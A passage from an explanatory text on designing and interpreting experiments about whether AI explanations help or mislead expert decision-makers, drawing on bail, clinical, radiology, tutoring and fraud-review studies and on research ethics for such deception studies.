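The no-explanation arm is hard to design because participants may refuse on principle to trust the model, and such a refusal reveals little about the effect of explanations. A fairer comparison gives every arm the same background, such as the model's purpose, its 83.28% accuracy and its labels for a few defendants, and adds an explanation in only some arms. The researcher also has to choose the sample defendants carefully, because two people with similar records but different races and labels could reveal the bias in every arm.

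In studies where participants decide cases with a model's help, the no-explanation arm shows the model's prediction alone. This is different from an arm with no model. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) included both. Half of its 300 crowd workers predicted whether defendants would reoffend, and the other half predicted whether people had high or low incomes. For each task, one group worked without the model, one saw its prediction, and one saw the prediction with a short rule that explained it.

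On the income task, people who saw the prediction were more accurate than people who worked alone, both with the rule ($p < 0.001$) and without it ($p < 0.01$). Adding the rule to the prediction made no significant difference ($p = 0.28$). Without the prediction-only group, a researcher might have credited the explanation for the improvement. On the reoffending task, none of the three groups differed significantly.

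### The bail arms as a two-by-two table

The four bail arms differ in whether the material shows the prohibited features and whether it shows the desired ones. A two-by-two table of the arms shows the effect of each choice.

| | Desired features not shown | Desired features shown | Effect of showing desired features |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Race and gender shown** | 9.1% (the model's own rules) | 10% | +0.9 points |
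| **Race and gender not shown** | 70% | 88% | +18 points |
| **Effect of hiding race and gender** | +60.9 points | +78 points | |

Hiding race and gender raised approval by about 69 points on average, while showing the desired features raised it by about 9. The desired features seem to matter only when race and gender are absent, perhaps because students treated race as a reason to reject the model outright. The groups were small, so the evidence for this pattern is weak.

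The table's top-left cell contains the model itself, while the other three contain approximations of it, so a comparison with that cell changes two things at once. For instance, moving from the 9.1% cell to the 10% cell adds the desired features but also replaces the exact rules with an explanation that is wrong about 1.1% of defendants. The effects of these two changes could cancel out.

The comparisons among the other three cells do not have this problem, because the same program produced all three explanations. In these comparisons, the effect of hiding race and gender is 78 points, and the effect of adding the desired features is 18. The main finding therefore does not depend on the flawed cell.

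A researcher could repair the table by filling the top-left cell with an imperfect explanation that shows race and gender but not the desired features. The true-model arm would then be outside the table and serve only to establish the correct verdict. However, the bail model is itself a rule set of the kind the program produces, so if the program may use race and gender, it could return the model's own rules, with a fidelity of 100%. The researcher would need to limit the program to fewer or shorter rules than the model has, so that its fidelity fell to about 98%.

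Even a repaired table would not isolate the effect of the word "race". When the program may not use race, it has to find other rules that reproduce the same labels, so the whole explanation changes. A dishonest vendor would also substitute other rules, so this is the right comparison for the bail study. To test the effect of mentioning race alone, a researcher could take the most persuasive explanation and add a rule that mentions race but changes no labels.

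### A fair model beside the biased one

All the students in the bail study judged the same biased model, so the results do not show whether the persuasive explanations would have raised approval of a good model just as much. The invented figures below show why this matters.

| What experts see (invented figures) | Approve the biased model | Approve the fair model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's rules | 10% | 85% | 75 points |
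| A few predictions and no explanation | 40% | 60% | 20 points |
| Explanation A | 70% | 90% | 20 points |
| Explanation B | 70% | 70% | 0 points |

A study with only the biased model would find no difference between explanations A and B, since each raises approval from 40% to 70%. Adding the fair model shows how they differ. Explanation A raises approval of both models by 30 points, so it is persuasive in general. Experts approve the biased model more often, but they still favour the fair one by the same margin. With explanation B, experts approve both models at the same rate, so they can no longer tell them apart.

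Suppose a court receives equal numbers of biased and fair models. If its experts see no explanation, 40% of the models they approve are biased. The share rises to 44% with explanation A and 50% with explanation B, which is no better than choosing at random. If the experts read the rules, the share falls to about 11%.

The two 30-point rises are equal in percentage points but not in odds. Going from 40% to 70% multiplies the odds by 3.5, while going from 60% to 90% multiplies them by 6. A researcher who wants to claim that an explanation affects both models equally should choose the scale before seeing the results.

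In one sense, the bail study already contains a fair model. The explanation with only the desired features is a set of rules that can label defendants, and those rules meet the students' standard. If a court adopted them as its model, students in the true-model arm for that model would read the same page as students who saw the misleading explanation of the biased model. Approval should be about 88% in both groups, and even an expert on bail could not tell from the page which model it described.

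Those rules are fair only in the inputs they use, since they give nearly every defendant the same label as the biased model. To study unequal outcomes, a researcher needs a fair model whose labels differ from the biased model's, like the processed model that Dodge and colleagues compared with the raw one.

### An explanation with no connection to the model

People may trust a model more just because it comes with an explanation, whatever the explanation contains. A placebo arm tests for this. *My, my, how can I resist you?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2023) compared no explanation with "bogus explanations", which sound plausible but have no basis in how the model works.

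Their 80 participants each guessed whether ten old Eurovision Song Contest entries had come first or last, using the lyrics and a 20-second clip of each. Afterwards, they saw the answers of an AI supposedly trained on artists, countries and lyrics, and could change their own. The researchers had made up the AI and generated its answers from each participant's guesses, so that it contradicted about half of the correct ones and was right only 50% of the time.

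Half of the participants also received an explanation of each answer. For each one, the researchers picked a random line from the song and had ChatGPT write a justification as though that line had influenced the prediction most. Some explanations praised the singer's delivery, which an AI with access only to the artist, country and lyrics could not have known about. No participant pointed this out, and only two of the 23 who commented on the explanations' plausibility called them implausible.

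The explanations did not make people follow the AI more. In both groups, participants switched to the AI's answer in an average of 8% of the cases where it contradicted theirs. Seven of the 40 people who saw explanations switched at least once, compared with ten of the 40 who didn't see them. On a trust scale from −2 to 2, the median was −0.22 with explanations and −0.55 without, but only 31 people completed that questionnaire. Spillner and colleagues found no statistically significant differences in switching or in how participants saw the AI.

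Chance differences between the groups make the results harder to interpret. Before anyone saw the AI's answers, the group that would receive explanations was right about 70% of the songs and the other group about 63%. The more accurate group also took longer, so its members may have switched answers less often because they had thought harder about their first ones. The study also had no group that received genuine explanations, so it cannot show whether people respond differently to genuine and bogus ones.

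A placebo for the bail study would need a different form. The students could not test an explanation against cases, so a rule set unconnected to the model would look as credible to them as a faithful one. If it mentioned missed court dates and omitted race, it would in effect be another misleading explanation. An empty text would work better, such as a paragraph of similar length saying that the model weighs many facts about each defendant and learned to do so from past records. Spillner and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations that conveyed no information affected trust about as much as real ones. If approval after an empty text were also near 88%, the choice of features in the misleading explanation would have added little to approval.

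### The hospital trial

The 2023 JAMA trial led by Sarah Jabbour crossed two factors: whether the model's predictions were standard or biased, and whether clinicians saw explanations of them. Its participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read nine vignettes (short case descriptions) of patients with acute respiratory failure. For each patient, they assessed whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) was a cause.

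The first two vignettes had no AI input and measured each clinician's baseline accuracy. The next six came with predictions, three from a standard model and three from a biased one. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see explanations with the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone. Each clinician therefore saw predictions from both kinds of model, but either always or never with explanations.

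trials.co's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, a copy of the trial's registration, describes two biased models besides the one that judged pneumonia by age. One gave a high likelihood of heart failure to every patient with a body mass index of 30 or more, and the other did the same for COPD whenever the X-ray had gone through a particular image filter. Each clinician encountered one of the three biases, and the predictions for the other two diagnoses remained standard. The model scored each diagnosis from 0 to 100. Clinicians in the explanation group saw a heatmap of the X-ray whenever a score exceeded 50. They did not know which predictions were biased.

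Baseline accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

| Predictions | Without explanations | With explanations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 | 1.5 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 | 2.2 |
| Gap between standard and biased | 14.2 | 13.5 | |

The biased predictions considerably reduced clinicians' accuracy, and the explanations did little to prevent this. If the heatmaps had alerted clinicians to the bias, they should have helped much more with the biased predictions than with the standard ones, but the gain was only 0.7 points larger. A useful benefit remains possible, because the confidence interval for the gain with biased predictions runs from a small loss to a recovery of more than half the lost accuracy.

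The 11.3-point fall probably understates the harm to the diagnosis the model was biased about, because the average also includes two diagnoses with standard predictions. According to The Hospitalist, a news outlet for hospital doctors, the fall came mainly from lower specificity, meaning clinicians diagnosed more conditions that patients did not have. This would be expected if clinicians followed models that predicted disease too often.

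The heatmaps in this trial revealed the model's bias by highlighting areas unrelated to the disease. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had considered these explanations obvious and expected clinicians to notice that the model was behaving incorrectly. The trial therefore tests whether explanations that reveal the bias protect people from a biased model, while the bail study tests whether explanations that hide the bias lead people to trust one. Clinicians could fail to benefit from a heatmap that reveals the bias without being any more likely to trust a misleading one.

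To test concealment in this setting, the researchers would need another arm in which the heatmap highlights the lungs while the model relies on age. The effect might be small, because the biased predictions alone misled many clinicians, who lost 11.3 points with no explanation, and those who paid little attention to an honest heatmap might also ignore a false one. By contrast, the law students saw no predictions for individual defendants, so they had almost nothing but the explanation to go on.

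The Hospitalist reports that the ninth vignette contained a clinical consultation by a hypothetical colleague instead of the AI. This is a useful comparison because clinicians who defer to the AI may defer just as readily to a human. But the vignette came after the other eight, so practice or fatigue could have affected the answers. The same concern applies to changes from baseline, because the two baseline vignettes always came first. It does not apply to the comparison between clinicians with and without explanations, because both groups followed the same order.

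### The same advice with shuffled explanations

The hospital trial varied the advice but always gave honest explanations for it. A test of insulin dosing instead kept the advice the same and replaced the explanations. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied a model that recommends doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. Its explanations list the ten items that most influenced a dose, such as a recent blood glucose reading, and show whether each raised or lowered it.

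In the main experiment, eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients in three steps. They first worked alone, then saw the model's dose, and finally saw the dose with its explanation. At least a week separated the steps, and the researchers did not tell the clinicians that the cases were the same. The average error, measured against the dose chosen by three specialists, fell from 1.14 units to 1.01 and then to 0.89. The improvement from the first step to the last was significant, but the gain from adding the explanation was not. Average confidence rose from 7.18 out of 10 to 7.79 and then to 8.49.

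For ten cases, He and colleagues replaced the genuine explanation in the last step with a faulty one. They shuffled the items and their effects, so the contribution of a glucose reading might appear beside the patient's age. Experts then checked that none of the shuffled explanations matched a rare but plausible clinical situation. The model's dose stayed the same, and the clinicians did not know that the explanations were wrong. The researchers report that the system's benefit weakened and in some cases reversed, and that junior doctors were particularly susceptible.

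Because the advice did not change, this comparison can show the effect of explanation quality. But its score combines dose accuracy with the doctor's confidence, so it cannot separate healthy doubt from a worse decision. A doctor who noticed that an explanation made no medical sense might reasonably become less confident while still choosing a good dose, and her score could fall. The finding about junior doctors also comes from only four people.

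The explanations in the two studies were also wrong in different ways. The shuffled items in the insulin test contradicted medical knowledge, whereas the bail explanations matched what the students wanted to see. The insulin test shows what may happen when generally good advice comes with a poor explanation, but it offers little evidence about what happens when a plausible explanation makes bad advice look good.

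He et al. acknowledge that the fixed order of the steps may have affected the results. By the last step, a clinician was considering the patient for the third time and might have improved even without an explanation. This is a serious problem for the comparison between working alone and using the full system. It matters less for the comparison between genuine and shuffled explanations, provided the cases were equally difficult, because both came last.

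Rotating the conditions between clinicians would avoid the problem. With 30 new cases, each clinician could see ten with the dose alone, ten with a genuine explanation and ten with a shuffled one, in random order. Across the group, every case would appear in all three conditions, so differences in difficulty would balance out, and no clinician would see a case twice.

### One condition per expert, or several

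In a between-person design, each expert sees one condition, as in the bail study. In a within-person design, each expert sees several conditions, and their responses are compared across them. A within-person design needs fewer experts because differences between people in skill or general trust largely cancel out.

Suppose scores have variance $\sigma^2$ in each of two conditions, and the same person's scores in the two conditions have correlation $\rho$. If the researcher splits $N$ experts into two equal groups, the variance of the estimated difference is $4\sigma^2/N$. If all $N$ experts complete both conditions, it is $2\sigma^2(1-\rho)/N$. With a correlation of 0.5, 25 experts who complete both conditions give the same precision as 100 experts split into two groups.

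Showing each participant several conditions reduces the number of participants needed only if seeing one condition does not change how people respond to the next. In the bail study it would, because a student who has read the race rule will still remember it when she sees an explanation of the same model that omits race.

Researchers often deal with order effects by having half the participants see the conditions in reverse. This balances effects such as fatigue, which are similar in either order, but not the effect of knowledge that only one condition provides. In an invented example, 88% of students approve the model when they see the misleading explanation first, but only 20% do when they see it after reading the rules, for an average of 54%. If 9% approve the model when shown the rules, whichever condition comes first, the estimated effect of concealment shrinks from 79 points to 45.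 The researcher could recover the right answer by using only each student's first verdict, but that turns the study back into a between-person design.

Within-person designs suit tasks with many separate cases. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes

 one such experiment. In that simulation, the researchers randomly decided for each virtual patient whether the physician would have AI assistance. Each consultation involved a new patient, so using the AI for one revealed little about the diagnosis of the next.

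Other researchers ask participants to judge the same case before and after seeing the AI's input. In *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026), doctors judged 20 chest X-rays for a collapsed lung, then saw the AI's annotation and said whether they would order a CT scan. Each doctor saw the cases in a different random order, which spreads the effects of practice across easy and difficult X-rays. But a doctor may change her mind simply because she has looked twice. The answer options also required doctors to say whether the AI had changed their decision, which they may not know.

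A trial listed by the University of California, San Francisco collects judgements before and after AI input, and varies whether that input is accurate or misleading. Seeing the case a second time should affect judgements about equally in both conditions, so a difference between them is easier to attribute to the AI input.

Asking participants for an answer before they see the AI's can change their behaviour. Spillner and colleagues suspect that their participants became attached to their initial guesses, which might explain why they rarely switched. A researcher can check this by adding a group that sees the AI's answer from the start.

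The hospital trial varied the predictions within clinicians and the explanations between clinicians. This kept clinicians without heatmaps from learning what heatmaps would have shown them. Carry-over between predictions was still possible. A clinician who noticed a heatmap over a collarbone might have distrusted every later prediction, including the standard model's. If many had done so, the standard model should have helped clinicians with explanations less than those without, but it helped them slightly more.

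Carry-over would be a bigger problem with explanations that worked, because participants are more likely to remember a bias in later cases if an explanation exposed it clearly. Researchers can limit this effect by randomising when the first biased case appears and comparing participants' responses to that case alone. When participants give a single verdict on a whole model, as in the bail study, a between-person design is safer, though it requires more experts.

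## Choosing the experts, the task and the instructions

Showing each expert only one condition requires more experts, and they are hard to recruit. Kraft, Theissler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics*, cite reviews in which only about 20% of evaluations of explanations involved users, and about 5% involved the intended users doing their real work. Their own study of AI help in reading sleep recordings had eight professionals. Many researchers instead recruit people who resemble the experts. Whether these substitutes are good enough depends on what participants need to know.

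Someone judging a bail model may draw on knowledge of bail (such as how well one missed court date predicts another), of which facts the law lets a court consider, and of how models work. A person may have one kind of knowledge without the others. An experienced judge may never have heard of proxies, and a statistician who thinks of them at once may not know what the law forbids.

Participants in the bail study mainly need to know the rules on which inputs a model may use, because the model's fault is that it uses race and gender. Clinicians in the hospital trial needed to know what pneumonia looks like. Knowledge of models probably affects how easily an explanation misleads someone, so a researcher should measure it even in a study that does not require it.

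### Law students in place of judges

Law students are a reasonable choice for a study about forbidden inputs, and nine in ten of those who read the bail model's rules rejected it. They are weaker substitutes for judges when assessing the model takes experience on the job. A judge who has set bail many times has a sense of who fails to return to court, so she might notice that a rule in the explanation is implausible. But she might also find the explanation more convincing than a student would, because it lists the missed court dates and jail terms that she considers in her own decisions. The bail study cannot show which effect would be larger.

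Judges also have more at stake than the students, whose online answers had no consequences. A judge who endorses a tool has to deal with its mistakes, and she can question the vendor before endorsing it.

The result therefore applies to legally trained people who say they know something about bail. A small replication with two groups of ten judges could test whether it extends to judges. If the gap were equally large among them, about one of the ten who read the rules would probably approve the model, compared with about nine of the ten who saw the most persuasive explanation.

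### Screening and recruiting experts

Self-ratings like the law students' are easy to collect, but a modest expert may rate herself below a confident beginner. Lakkaraju and Bastani give no separate results for the 16 students who claimed in-depth knowledge, and each of the four arms would have had only three or four of them.

For a better record, the researcher could also ask how many bail hearings each person has attended and whether they have used a risk assessment tool, then test their knowledge of the law with two or three short scenarios. Another question might ask whether rules that never mention age could closely imitate a model that uses age. Age is a safer example than race, which would reveal the study's purpose. This question should still come after the main task, because it teaches participants something that might protect them from misleading explanations. If participants will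 be deciding cases, the researcher can measure their skill directly by giving them a few cases before any AI help, as the hospital trial did.

Commercial panels can supply useful numbers of specialists. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) used a market research firm to recruit and pay licensed radiologists in the United States. Of the 156 people who consented between 21 November and 1 December 2025, 42 did not finish, 11 failed an attention check and two were duplicate entries. The remaining 101 radiologists had an average of 13.6 years of medical experience, and each diagnosed 20 patients, for a total of 2,020 assessments.

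Losing a third of the participants can bias any randomised comparison. If one arm's explanations are long and tedious, impatient people may drop out of that arm, and the arms will then differ in the participants' patience as well as in the explanations they saw. Researchers should report how many people started and finished in each arm.

### Whether expertise protects people

In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compared 47 trained tutors with 48 untrained people from the recruitment site Prolific. Everyone first took a short lesson on effective praise, which is sincere and given for effort rather than ability. Both groups then judged whether a tutor had praised a student effectively.

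Each person then judged 20 responses in each of five conditions. One condition had no AI. In the other four, participants saw GPT-4's verdict alone, with a written explanation, with highlighted passages, or with both. In each set of 20, the AI was right about 16 responses and wrong about four. The table's figures for judgments with AI are averages over the four AI conditions.

| | Trained tutors | Prolific participants |
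|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without AI | 69.6% | 71.4% |
| Accuracy with AI | 71.6% | 75.5% |
| Errors where the AI's verdict was wrong: working alone | 51.6% | 53.6% |
| Errors where the AI's verdict was wrong: with AI | 69.6% | 79.6% |
| Errors where the AI's verdict was right: working alone | 25.1% | 22.3% |
| Errors where the AI's verdict was right: with AI | 18.1% | 10.8% |

Wrong advice raised the tutors' error rate by 18 percentage points and the other group's by 26. Right advice lowered error rates by 7 points for the tutors and 11.5 for the others. The advice therefore affected the tutors about two-thirds as much in either direction. It seems the tutors were generally reluctant to follow the AI, more than they were good at spotting its mistakes. Because the AI was right four times out of five, they got fewer answers right than they would have without this reluctance.

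The tutors were also no more accurate than the others when they worked alone ($p = 0.45$), so the study may not have compared groups that differed in skill at the task. The tutors were young, with a mean age of 22, and the lesson may have taught the Prolific group much of what the tutors already knew. Researchers could check the tutors' expertise only because the study included a condition with no AI.

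Only experts took part in the radiology experiment, so it can show how often experts follow bad advice but not whether laypeople would follow it more often. The cases came from a teaching series in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The radiologists read a short description, looked at one or two scans and typed a diagnosis. Three of the four groups also saw advice from GPT-4, in different formats.

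| Advice | Radiologists | Accuracy of the advice | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | | | |
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 24 | 75% | 25–31% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| Five possible diagnoses, each briefly justified | 30 | 65% (first on the list) | 63–80% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
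| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 23 | 80% | 30% | +12.2 points (p = 0.001) |

The ranges depend on whether the text accompanying a wrong diagnosis was correct. Even the most cautious group followed at least a quarter of the wrong diagnoses. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five diagnoses looks complete and discourages doctors from thinking of a sixth, while step-by-step reasoning gives them something to check.

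That explanation is plausible, but the number of errors GPT-4 made also differed between formats. It was wrong about five patients in one format, seven in another and four in the third. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the patients for whom the advice was equally right or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant advantage.

Accuracy patterns were broadly similar for radiologists with more than 12 years of experience and those with fewer. Specialists also did better with the AI's step-by-step reasoning than without AI on patients within their specialism. But overall accuracy combines cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong, so these results don't show whether long experience protects doctors from being misled by a wrong AI diagnosis. Kraft and colleagues cite an earlier study by Gaube and colleagues in which less experienced clinicians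 gained most from explanations and experienced ones did not gain significantly.

Neither experiment used explanations designed to hide a bias, but the results give researchers good reason not to assume that experts will be immune to such explanations.

### One verdict on a model, or decisions about many cases

Each of the 41 law students judged a whole model once. This task suits global explanations, but it produced only 41 answers.

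A researcher can instead ask experts to decide a series of cases with the help of the model and local explanations. This resembles the daily work of a judge or doctor and yields far more data per person. However, the researcher learns less about radiologists in general from 20 answers by one radiologist than from one answer by each of 20 radiologists.

A series of cases can also fail to show the bias at all. A participant sees only the predictions for the people in front of her. If the model would have given every one of them the same label whatever their race, it behaves exactly like a fair model for as long as she is watching. Let $q$ be the share of cases in which the bias changes the output. If the researcher draws $n$ cases at random, the chance that a participant sees at least one of them is

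$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

With $q = 2\%$ and 20 cases, a participant has a 33% chance of seeing any sign of the bias. Most of those who did would see only one odd prediction, so the researcher has to choose the cases deliberately.

### Questions that participants cannot check

Explanations may matter more when people have no other way to tell whether an answer is right. In *Explaining the Unexplainable*, Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues (2024) asked 162 participants questions that most people can hardly check: whether a person was at high risk of a stroke, whether it would rain the next day or whether a water source was safe to drink. Each participant answered eight questions, first alone and then after seeing the prediction of a system called SAL3.

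SAL3 guessed at random, and the researchers chose cases in which it was right half the time. One group also saw an explanation of each prediction. For example, the explanation for one prediction of a low risk of stroke was that 86.36% of people with similar values were at low risk. The figures came from real records, but SAL3 did not use them to make its predictions.

Among participants who initially disagreed with SAL3, the explanations roughly doubled the odds of switching to its answer (odds ratio 2.18, confidence interval 1.04 to 4.56). The interval is wide, so the true effect could be much larger or close to zero. Participants who saw explanations also reported more trust in the system.

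In the Eurovision experiment by Spillner and colleagues, baseless explanations from an invented AI did not make people switch more often. This result could differ from that of Sadeghi and colleagues because people who have just heard a song have their own opinion of it, while few people know what a given concentration of solids means for drinking water. But Sadeghi and colleagues used only questions that were hard to check. To show that this difficulty mattered, they would also have needed questions that were easy to check, with the same kinds of explanation.

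The students in the bail study saw no individual cases, so they could check even less, whereas a radiologist can look at the scan again. A researcher should let participants check about as much as they could at work. If they can check less, the study may exaggerate the effect of a misleading explanation, and if they can check more, it may hide that effect.

### Choosing the cases

To test whether a model uses a forbidden input, the researcher can build matched pairs of cases that differ only in that input. For example, one pair could describe a 28-year-old woman with no convictions, no children and a low wage, who lives without a partner and did not go to college. The bail model labels her risky if she is African American and not risky if she is White.

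The same model can also err in the other direction. It labels a man with a prior felony and an active crime status, who pays rent and lives with a partner, as risky if he is White. If he is African American, it ignores his record and labels him not risky. The cases should include pairs like this too, or participants will see a simpler bias than the model has.

An expert who sees both members of a pair may notice that only their race differs and guess the purpose of the study. The researcher can avoid this by giving each expert one member of every pair, chosen at random. With 20 pairs, each expert judges 20 different defendants, and the researcher can still compare decisions about the two versions across experts. Pairs that differ only in race will not expose a model that uses zip code instead, so testing that model requires pairs that differ in zip code.

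**How often the model is wrong.** If the model makes errors at a realistic rate, there may be too few to study, but if it makes many, participants may learn to ignore it. SAL3 is wrong on 50% of yes/no questions, which is no better than guessing. The AI in the tutoring study was wrong 20% of the time, but Chen and colleagues made its first five suggestions in each condition correct so that early mistakes would not put people off. All four errors therefore fell in the remaining 15 suggestions, a rate of 27%. Their results describe people who had a good first experience of the AI, which may have made them more willing to follow it later.

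A researcher can include a higher share of biased cases than a court would see and correct for this afterwards. Suppose that experts follow the model in 70% of the biased cases and 85% of the others, and that biased cases make up 30% of the experiment but 5% of real cases. The expected rate of following the model in practice is then $0.05 \times 70\% + 0.95 \times 85\% \approx 84\%$. The correction assumes that experts would behave the same way if biased cases were rarer, so the share in the experiment should not be extreme.

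The model's errors should not all point the same way, unless that is the bias under study. Sadeghi and colleagues balanced their rain and water questions, so each possible prediction was right once and wrong once. But in the stroke questions, both low-risk predictions were right and both high-risk ones were wrong. A participant who assumed that most people are at low risk would have seemed very good at spotting SAL3's mistakes. The right and wrong stroke predictions also came with different types of explanation, so those four cases cannot separate the effect of the explanation type from the effect of the prediction being right.

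Spitzer and colleagues showed each radiologist the patients in a different random order, but participants in the SAL3 study all saw the tasks in the same order. A fixed order is fair to both groups, but it makes it hard to tell the effect of a question's difficulty from the effect of its coming late in the study.

**Time limits.** Researchers can base the time limit on how long experts have in their real job, and record how long participants spend. If the limit is too tight, participants might not read the explanations. With no limit, they can take more care than a busy court would allow. Tutors in Chen and colleagues' study spent about 6 seconds on a response when they saw only the AI's verdict and about 10 when they also saw a written explanation. The radiology experiment required at least 10 seconds per patient and set no maximum.

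Spitzer and colleagues paid no bonus for correct diagnoses, because doctors do not normally receive one. In a bail study, a bonus for matching recorded outcomes could reward participants for following a biased model they object to, because the model predicts 83% of those outcomes correctly.

### How a more realistic setting changed a result

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues) repeated an earlier experiment under conditions closer to real work. In the original, published by Jesus and colleagues in 2021, three professional fraud analysts reviewed online purchases with a model's help. Half of the purchases were fraudulent, and the analysts could only approve or decline them. Jesus and colleagues reported that explanations made the analysts more accurate.

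The new study used the same three analysts but different purchases, of which 15% were fraudulent, as in the real system. The analysts could now also pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague. Amarasinghe and colleagues measured success by the share of possible revenue lost to wrong decisions, since letting a fraud through costs the retailer more than blocking a real customer. The study had seven conditions with 500 purchases each.

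When analysts saw the model's fraud score, their average decision time fell from 79 seconds to 51 and their accuracy rose from 77% to 82%, but the loss did not fall appreciably. Adding explanations to the score improved neither accuracy nor revenue, and two of the three explanation methods slowed the analysts by about 15 seconds per purchase. But the analysts felt more confident with explanations. Explanations that listed random or irrelevant features led to similar losses and accuracy.

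The better measure of success cannot be the whole reason for the new result, because explanations did not improve plain accuracy either. The lower fraud rate or the option to escalate may have mattered, or the first result may have been partly luck. Amarasinghe and colleagues changed the measure, the fraud rate and the option to escalate together, and the analysts went through the experimental conditions in sequence, so practice may also have affected the comparison. Their study shows that a benefit found in a simplified setting can disappear in a realistic one, but not which simplification was responsible.

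A study of misleading explanations could overstate the harm they do. An explanation might fool participants who can only answer yes or no, but do little harm where people can ask a colleague.

### What the survey may have taught the students

The law students took a survey on prohibited features before the test, so some may have read the later material with race and gender in mind.

All four arms took the survey, so it cannot by itself explain why they differed, but it may have widened the gap between them. A student who is looking for race will find it quickly in the model's rules and reject the model. The same student may become less wary if an explanation meets her own criteria by omitting race and including missed court dates. Without the survey, more students might have overlooked the race rule, and more might have asked what the explanation left out.

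The remedy is to use separate samples. With 60 students, for example, the researcher could randomly choose 20 to vote on the features and test the other 40. Both groups would come from the same population, so the votes should represent the norms of the 40 who did not vote. This leaves fewer experts for the test, but a vote as clear as the one on race and gender does not need many voters.

The one disadvantage of the split is that the researcher no longer knows whether a particular student who approved the model objects to using race. She can ask at the end, but the answers may reflect what the student has just read. To measure the priming, she could give everyone the survey and randomize whether each student takes it before or after the test. If the gap between the arms is similar in both groups, taking the survey first did little harm.

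Consent forms and introductions can prime people too. If a study is advertised as research on racial bias in algorithms, participants already know what to look for. Goyal and colleagues delayed mentioning fairness in their lending study.

### The wording of the question and the warning

Most students approved the model when the explanation left out race, despite the warning that the explanations were correlational. It is unclear whether they ignored the warning or did not see what it implied.

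A plainer warning would say that the model may use features that do not appear in the explanation. The researcher could randomly give some participants the technical warning and others the plain one. If the plain version sharply reduced approval of the model, a court could protect its judges with a one-sentence warning. After participants decide whether to approve the model, the researcher could ask all of them whether it might use a feature that the explanation omits, to see who understood the warning.

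The question described the material as "an explanation generated by state-of-the-art ML". A student could easily take this praise for the method as praise for the model. The wording is unlikely to explain the 79-point gap, since students in every arm read it, but it may have raised approval where the material gave them no strong reason to say no. "An explanation generated by a computer program" would have been neutral.

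The phrase also slightly misdescribed the material in the true-model arm, where students read the model's own rules but the question called them an explanation of a black box. Students who doubted that the rules were exact had less reason to distrust the model because of them. If this had any effect, it would make the measured gap too small.

The students also had to answer yes or no. A careful lawyer might want to see the error rates for each racial group first, but she could say so only in her written reasons. Researchers could add a third answer, similar to the fraud analysts' option to escalate, such as "I would need more information", with a space to say what. If many students chose it after reading the misleading explanation, the explanation would be less dangerous than an approval rate of 88% implies. The researchers could then give them the information they asked for and see whether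 they changed their minds.

### Deception, ethics review and debriefing

The researcher has to withhold some information from participants, which can include the study's purpose, the model's bias and the existence of other arms. If the law students had known that the researchers built the model to be objectionable and the explanation to hide the fault, their answers would not have shown whether the explanation could mislead them. The researcher should still tell participants how long the study takes, what will happen to their data and that they can leave.

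Withholding the study's purpose is easier to defend than lying to participants. Researchers can ask participants to suppose that a court is considering the model, instead of falsely claiming that courts already use it, and participants still have to make the same judgement. Giving the tool an invented name also prevents participants from confusing it with a product they may encounter at work.

Standard 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's *Ethical Principles of Psychologists and Code of Conduct* (2017) allows psychologists to deceive participants only if the study's expected value justifies it and no effective method without deception is feasible. They must explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and allow participants to withdraw their data. A revision of the code was still in draft in August 2026, when the association's *Ethics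 Committee Presents* programme included a session on it.

US federal rules on research with human participants, known as the Common Rule, exempt some brief and harmless behavioural studies from most requirements. A study that misleads people about its nature or purpose qualifies only if they agree beforehand to be misled. Otherwise, an ethics board can approve a consent form that omits the purpose if the risk is minimal, the research would be impracticable without the omission, and the omission does not harm participants' rights or welfare.

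Ethics boards approved the radiology and tutoring studies. Sadeghi and colleagues, who told participants they were helping to label data for the future development of SAL3, report that their university's regulations did not require a formal review. Lakkaraju and Bastani mention neither an ethics review nor a debriefing, though either may have taken place.

Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the study was about. Under *Principle H* of the American Psychological Association's 1982 guidance, it includes trying to correct any misconceptions participants have formed. For the bail study, a thorough debriefing would show the model's rules beside the explanation, point out the race rule and say that no court uses this model. Participants in the SAL3 study should learn that its statements about stroke risk and safe water were random guesses, and radiologists should see the correct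 diagnosis for each patient.

If participants know one another, as students at one law school may, an early debriefing could spoil the study for those who have not yet taken part. The researcher can wait to debrief anyone until the last person has finished, as long as she has a way to reach everyone.

The researcher should also check that the debriefing worked by asking each participant which features the model uses and whether they would still deploy it. In the bail study, this would have produced a second answer from every student who approved the model after seeing a misleading explanation. Some would probably have changed their answer because they could tell what the researcher expected. But if a student read the race rule and still approved the model, that would be evidence that the explanation had not misled her.

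## Measuring trust

The bail study recorded each student's opinion of the model as a single yes or no. These answers are easy to collect and report, but two students can give the same answer for different reasons. A researcher can learn more from a numerical rating, a questionnaire or a written answer, though these take more of the experts' time and have their own errors.

### One question on deployment

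A yes/no question suits a decision that is itself yes or no, such as whether a court adopts a model. The results are also easy to understand, as with 88% against 9.1%.

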